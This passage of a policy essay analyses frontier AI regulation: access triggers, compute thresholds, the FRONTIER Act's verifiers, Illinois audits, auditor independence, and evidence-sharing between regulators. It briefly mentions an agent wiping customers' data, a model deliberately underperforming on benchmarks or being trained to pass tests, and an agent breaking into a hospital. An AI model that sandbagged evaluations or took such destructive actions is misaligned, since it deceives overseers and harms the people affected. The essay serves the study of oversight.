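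An access rule might require an assessment before any agent could start training runs or change files with an administrator's password. Heron's maker would need one in the spring, when it first gave Heron such powers. If the rule also covered other companies, the hosting company would need one in October. This is the only one of the four repairs that would apply directly to the agent that wiped the customers' data. Hacker and Holweg's risk check for fine-tuned models follows similar reasoning.

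Regulators would struggle to verify these triggers because a company would decide for itself whether it "relied" on Heron, and it could train a model to do well on the relevant tests. Training compute is easier to check and, for a given type of model, correlates strongly with ability, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Kwon and Casper mention a compromise, a limit on the total computing power a company spends running a model before it must comply. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If Heron has 10^12 parameters and 500 engineers each use 100 million tokens a day, the company uses

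2 × 10^12 × 500 × 10^8 = 10^23 FLOP a day.

With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the maker would have to comply after ten days. With a limit of 10^25, it would have to comply after 100 days, by which time Heron would already be on sale. An inspector could check the total against the company's computing records, but the total is a poor measure of danger, since an agent could break into a hospital on its first day.

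King suggests keeping the compute threshold and adding benchmarks, so that a model would also count as frontier if it scored high enough on tests chosen by the Commerce Department. King also wants officials to be able to lower the threshold, which the bill only lets them raise. Combining the two measures seems sensible, since the compute threshold could cover a large model that deliberately underperformed on the tests, and benchmarks could cover small but capable models.

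Access rules could be expensive if they applied to every business that gives an agent a password. Lawmakers could keep the cost down by asking ordinary businesses only for basic precautions, such as separate backups. Kwon and Casper note that regulators could introduce new triggers through guidance, revised definitions or delegated rules.

No law described here has a general access trigger. The FRONTIER Act comes close for developers, because adding a feature, offering fine-tuning or releasing weights could count as a "substantial modification" if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report. OpenAI already has an internal rule of this kind, which requires monitoring whenever staff give tools to a sufficiently capable model during testing.

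### Audit the safety case

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the governor signed the law on 6 July. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and to assess its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The framework has to address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the audit should cover those risks too.

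Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety procedures to showing that they work as intended. But a company that promised very little in its framework could still pass.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar compliance audit for large developers, but for very large ones it adds an assessment of whether their precautions are good enough. A licensed "independent verification organisation", or verifier, would carry it out.

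| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the rules on frameworks? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who chooses the checker? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
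| Can officials read the full report? | The law gives them no explicit right. | Unclear, because two clauses point different ways. | Yes, on request |

Suppose a verifier finishes a report on 1 March. It must send the report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before the government sees it. The developer has until 15 March to say how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate, and the developer must pass this opinion to the Under Secretary by 31 March.

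An outside verifier would therefore have to sign a conclusion about the overall risk, which no regime requires today. The assessment would also cover the company's internal use of the model. If the verifier later decided that its conclusion no longer held, for example because the model had gained new abilities, the verifier would have seven days to report that.

The standard is looser than it first appears, because under the bill precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The bill doesn't require that the people who bear the risk be the ones who benefit.

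A bad opinion would not automatically stop a model either. The bill's fines for very large developers cover failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government. Later regulations could require corrective action, but the bill leaves the details to the Commerce Department. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The FRONTIER Act would at least require someone to assess whether they are, and its emergency orders provide a backstop, but only for imminent catastrophes.

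A thorough audit also takes time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest typically takes a few weeks, with access to several versions of a model. The next takes months or longer and includes unredacted safety cases, staff interviews and the ability to remove every safeguard. AISI spent four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, much less time than the lowest level typically takes, though it was testing capabilities rather than conducting an audit.

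METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff needed. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to examine one question. A verifier that examined four such questions twice a year would need about 220 person-weeks a year, or roughly five full-time people. A company spending billions on AI could easily pay for that, but finding enough skilled people with no ties to the industry would be harder.

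The timetable is slow for this technology. If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, the licensing rules would have been due in January 2027. If the first verifier able to take on a client had then received its licence in July 2027, very large developers would have had until July 2028 to hire a verifier.

### Can an auditor be independent of its client?

Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier might be lenient with them. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer might also like one known for leniency. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, says the government's power to revoke a licence keeps verifiers accountable when their work proves inadequate. That power is useful, but the government may use it late, since a poor verifier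 could go years without a catastrophe that exposes its mistakes.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But protection this broad would remove one of their main reasons to be careful.

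Financial auditing has had the same problem. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. A US Senate investigation criticised Enron's board for letting Andersen do consulting and internal audit work as well as the outside audit. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

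The FRONTIER Act applies some of these lessons. It would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. Congress would also receive a yearly report on whether the market for verifiers was competitive and independent.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. OpenAI's experience in the Hugging Face case supports this, because investigators needed to know what each team had seen in May and June, and an auditor arriving in December would depend on whatever the company had kept. Kwon and Casper similarly suggest requiring companies to log changes to their systems, evaluations and incidents as they happen.

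Accounting is an imperfect model for AI verification. Financial auditors apply detailed standards to past transactions, while an AI verifier must estimate the chance of something that may never have happened. A large accounting firm also has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm. Only a few developers would qualify as very large, so a verifier might depend on one or two of them for most of its income.

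Support for audits has nevertheless grown. New York dropped an audit duty from the RAISE Act, but a bill in the New York State Senate would now add rules on outside verification that developers comply with their own frameworks. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has ordered a study of licensed verifiers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the federal plan. Company practice is also moving toward audits, as Anthropic plans yearly reviews and the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

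### Let regimes use each other's evidence

The remaining proposal is to agree on standards for evidence, so that one good test can serve several authorities. Suppose the British institute tests Heron's hacking ability. The AI Office and a federal verifier could both use the result if the institute reported which version it tested, with what scaffold, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. Heron's maker would save time, and scarce experts could test something else.

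The regimes already have enough in common to make this possible. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary texts and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It also cites an Oxford study that found close alignment between companies' frameworks and the EU's Code. CSIS attributes this agreement mainly to the same companies and experts helping to shape many of the texts. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the measures are right than if each government had reached them separately.

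The regimes agree less on scope. A European assessment of manipulation, for example, would be little use to California. Authorities could therefore draw up a list of who covers what. The British institute might lead on cyberattacks, the American centre on weapons tests that need classified information, and the AI Office on manipulation. The list would show no one covering agents built by companies like the web host, which might prompt someone to do so.

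Someone would have to write the standards, and King proposes that the American testing centre develop shared methods without becoming a regulator. He notes that the June draft would have given it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. Another candidate is a self-regulatory organisation like those in American finance. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is actively considering one for AI. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Critics fear that such a body would be captured by the industry or would write stifling rules. The reply in Lawfare is that carefully designed governance and a supervisor able to check the body can limit both dangers.

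Sharing evidence can also remove useful duplication. If two testers each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the second tester accepts the first one's result instead of testing, the ability will be missed 20% of the time.

Aviation shows how serious the consequences can be when regulators rely on assessments by companies or other regulators. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and regulators abroad had relied heavily on the FAA. An international review in 2019 found that the FAA had known too little about the system to judge independently whether Boeing's certification plans for it were adequate. In 2020 Congress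 required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say over which company employees do delegated work. European regulators did their own review before letting the plane fly again.

European regulators could insist on that review because an airliner needs their approval to carry passengers in Europe, but nobody has to approve a frontier model before release. An aircraft design also stays fairly stable once certified, but a shared test of Heron could be out of date within weeks. Recognition would therefore have to expire quickly and cover only the version tested.

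Authorities can keep much of the benefit of duplication by sharing evidence without adopting each other's conclusions. The AI Office could accept the British institute's raw results, judge for itself what they mean, and repeat a sample of the tests. This would save less money than adopting the institute's conclusions, and sharing the results would add to the risk of leaks. Authorities could send staff to read especially sensitive material on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act lets large developers require their compliance auditors to do the same.

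The FRONTIER Act would improve the flow of information within the United States. Developers would have 72 hours to report any theft of a model's weights or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. But the bill would reduce the number of independent regulators. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to be aimed at existing laws too, since the summary names those of California, New York and Illinois as examples.

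If the bill passed in this form, Illinois's first audit might never take place. A state attorney general who thought a federal verifier was too lenient could read the verifier's report, challenge excessive redactions and sue the developer for breaking the federal rules, but probably couldn't require a second assessment.
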